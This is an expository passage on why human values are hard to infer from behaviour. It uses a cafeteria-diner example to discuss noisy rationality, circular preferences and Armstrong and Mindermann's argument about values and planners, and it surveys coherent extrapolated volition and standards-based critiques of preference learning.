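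Suppose the cafeteria puts cake in front on 70 percent of days. The diner then takes cake 70 percent of the time, and with β set to 1, the best-fitting utility function rates cake about 0.85 higher than fruit. If cake is in front on only 30 percent of days, the same calculation rates fruit about 0.85 higher. The inferred values reverse, although the diner hasn't changed. The function also predicts poorly. In the first case, it predicts cake every day and is wrong 30 percent of the time, while the rule "takes whatever is in front" is always right.

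Circular preferences show more precisely what a utility function leaves out when it fits someone's choices poorly. Suppose another diner would pay $4 to swap fruit for cake, $1 to swap jelly for fruit and $1 to swap cake for jelly. If we choose utilities, in dollars, to minimise the sum of the squared errors between their differences and these prices, we get 1 for cake, 0 for jelly and −1 for fruit.

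| Swap | Price the diner would pay | Utility gap | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit for cake | $4 | $2 | $2 |
| Jelly for fruit | $1 | −$1 | $2 |
| Cake for jelly | $1 | −$1 | $2 |

The amount left over is the same at every step of the circle and adds up to $6, which is what a trader could take from the diner by leading them round the circle once. No utility function can represent this leftover part. In this example, it accounts for two thirds of the sum of the squared prices.

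The fitted function also reverses two of the diner's three preferences, putting jelly above fruit and cake above jelly. To reverse as few as possible, we could rank cake first, fruit second and jelly last, which reverses only one. The "closest" utility function therefore depends on which kind of error matters more, and somebody has to decide that. If all three prices were $1, the squared-error method would give the desserts equal utilities and discard all the diner's preferences. Reversing one preference would keep the other two, but the choice of which to reverse would be arbitrary, as it was for the job candidate.

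Noisy rationality, which treats mistakes as random, fails in a different way when people repeat the same mistake. If a smoker tries to quit every morning and fails every afternoon, the model implies that they want to smoke in the afternoon. To infer anything else, we need some idea of how the person goes wrong.

### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that a computer can't learn a person's values and their characteristic mistakes together without further assumptions. This is true even if we already know what the person would do in every situation.

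They divide any explanation of the behaviour into two parts. A reward function R records how much the person values each action in each situation. A planner p is whatever turns those values into behaviour, including all the person's biases. If π stands for the complete record of what the person would do, an explanation fits when p(R) = π. The diner's behaviour fits all of these explanations:

| Explanation | What the diner values | How the diner chooses |
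|---|---|---|
| Perfect maximiser | 1 for whatever they actually do, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest value |
| Perfect minimiser | −1 for whatever they actually do, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest value |
| No values | 0 for everything | Follows a fixed rule |
| A more sensible explanation | Fruit a little more than cake | Tries to get what they value, but the display distracts them |

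Any values can fit the diner's choices if we assume a suitable planner. For example, we can assume that the diner loves jelly above everything and has a planner that ignores this and takes whichever of cake and fruit is in front.

Scientists usually deal with such a surplus of explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can write the explanation down. Their argument that this doesn't help has four steps:

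1. Any explanation that fits must contain a full description of the behaviour, because applying the planner to the values produces it. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour.
2. The first three explanations in the table add very little to that description. For example, the perfect maximiser needs only a line that assigns 1 to each action the person takes, and another that picks the highest number.
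3. These three explanations are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.
4. Given any sensible explanation, we can reverse all the values and have the planner reverse them back before using them. This fits the same behaviour and takes barely any more code, so simplicity can't even tell us whether the diner likes fruit or hates it.

They also conjecture that the sensible explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision. In support, they cite evidence that people disagree about what counts as irrational. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could be designed in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible explanation.

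Acting on the wrong explanation could have serious consequences. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever an adviser does, there is some reward function under which the loss is at least half the worst possible loss. Behaviour alone can't rule out that reward function, because every reward function fits the behaviour.

Asking the diner doesn't avoid the problem, because an answer is behaviour too. It counts as evidence only if we assume that people usually try to tell the truth about what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they concern what counts as valuing something or choosing well, and we can't derive them from observation. They point out that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must already share many of these assumptions.

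A few modest assumptions rule out several explanations of the diner's choices. If we assume that people get what they value more often than chance would allow, we can reject the minimiser and the diner with no values. If we also assume that a dessert's place on the counter has no value in itself, we can reject the maximiser. But we still can't tell whether the diner prefers cake or fruit, since the display could be overriding either preference. To tell, we would need a more specific assumption, such as that regret after eating cake shows that choosing it was a mistake.

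### Partial preferences and better-informed wishes

In 2019 Armstrong published a research agenda for building a utility function out of such assumptions. He started from partial preferences, his term for the limited comparisons people make when they imagine one thing being different. The diner might prefer cake when imagining its taste at the counter, but fruit when imagining being ill after a visit to the doctor. Armstrong planned to turn each comparison into a small utility function, weight it by how strongly the person feels, and add the functions together. The person's preferences about their own preferences, such as wishing they cared less about sugar, would adjust the weights.

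When partial preferences conflict, the result depends on their weights. Suppose taste favours cake by 3 and health favours fruit by 4. With equal weights, fruit wins. If taste has a weight of 0.6 and health 0.4, cake wins by 1.8 to 1.6. How strongly somebody feels may also depend on what they are looking at, just as their choices do. Armstrong accepted that no result would be uniquely correct, and aimed for a utility function good enough to avoid disastrous outcomes. His proposal therefore describes how to construct a utility function that respects a person's values, but doesn't show that they already had one.

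Eliezer Yudkowsky had made a more ambitious proposal in 2004, called coherent extrapolated volition, that a powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, could think for longer and were closer to the people they wished to be. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box B respects what he wants better than giving him box A.

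Fred's case is easy because he has one aim and one false belief. The diner may have no false beliefs, and their wishes could develop in more than one direction. They might lose interest in cake if they first learn more about heart disease, but if they first take up baking, they might come to love cake so much that the same medical facts no longer change their mind. Somebody has to decide which of these histories counts as an improvement, or how to combine them. Yudkowsky recognised that extrapolated wishes could diverge or contradict each other, and wanted the AI to act only where they largely agreed. Like Bernheim and Rangel's method, this avoids settling conflicts arbitrarily but leaves some of them unresolved.

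### Standards instead of preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) questions whether researchers trying to make AI systems act in accordance with human values should be looking for a utility function at all. It argues that a single utility function can't represent values that people are unable to rank against each other, and that preferences are not basic, because people construct them from reasons and values. Knowing that the diner chose fruit doesn't tell us whether they thought it healthier, kinder to animals or less greedy, and those reasons would affect their choice if the menu changed.

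They accept that a utility function can work for narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh everything on one scale. For other cases, they propose that the people an AI system affects should negotiate and agree on standards suited to its social role, and that the system should follow those standards. An assistant in the cafeteria could describe both desserts accurately, mention the diner's allergy and bring what the diner asks for, without having to work out whether the diner secretly prefers cake.

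Someone who favours learning preferences could reply that negotiated standards have the same problem, because the people negotiating them will rely on their own preferences, which may be just as inconsistent. Standards also conflict. If the diner has asked for help with a diet and then orders cake, a good assistant might obey or might object, and weighing those options looks much like comparing utilities.

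These replies show that standards don't remove every hard choice. But people can agree on how an assistant should behave without agreeing on what is good for the diner, much as patients with different values can agree that doctors should be honest. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also keep some of the mathematics of utility. The alternatives they list include representations with several scales or with ranges of values, which can leave some options unranked against each other.

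Smart, Ahmed and colleagues developed the criticism in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (August 2026) by examining how researchers use the word "values". They read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most didn't define values. The papers relied heavily on preferences as a substitute, which Smart and colleagues think can reduce complicated, culturally specific ideas to choices between two options. They also worry that as researchers replace human judges with AI models, people will have fewer ways to contest the values a system learns.

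The way Smart and colleagues selected papers probably exaggerates the reliance on preferences. They started from four influential papers, all closely associated with training AI on human comparisons or feedback, and looked at work that cited them. Research that approaches values differently was therefore less likely to enter the sample. The selection method does not as easily explain why so few papers define values, since they kept only papers that treated values as a central topic.
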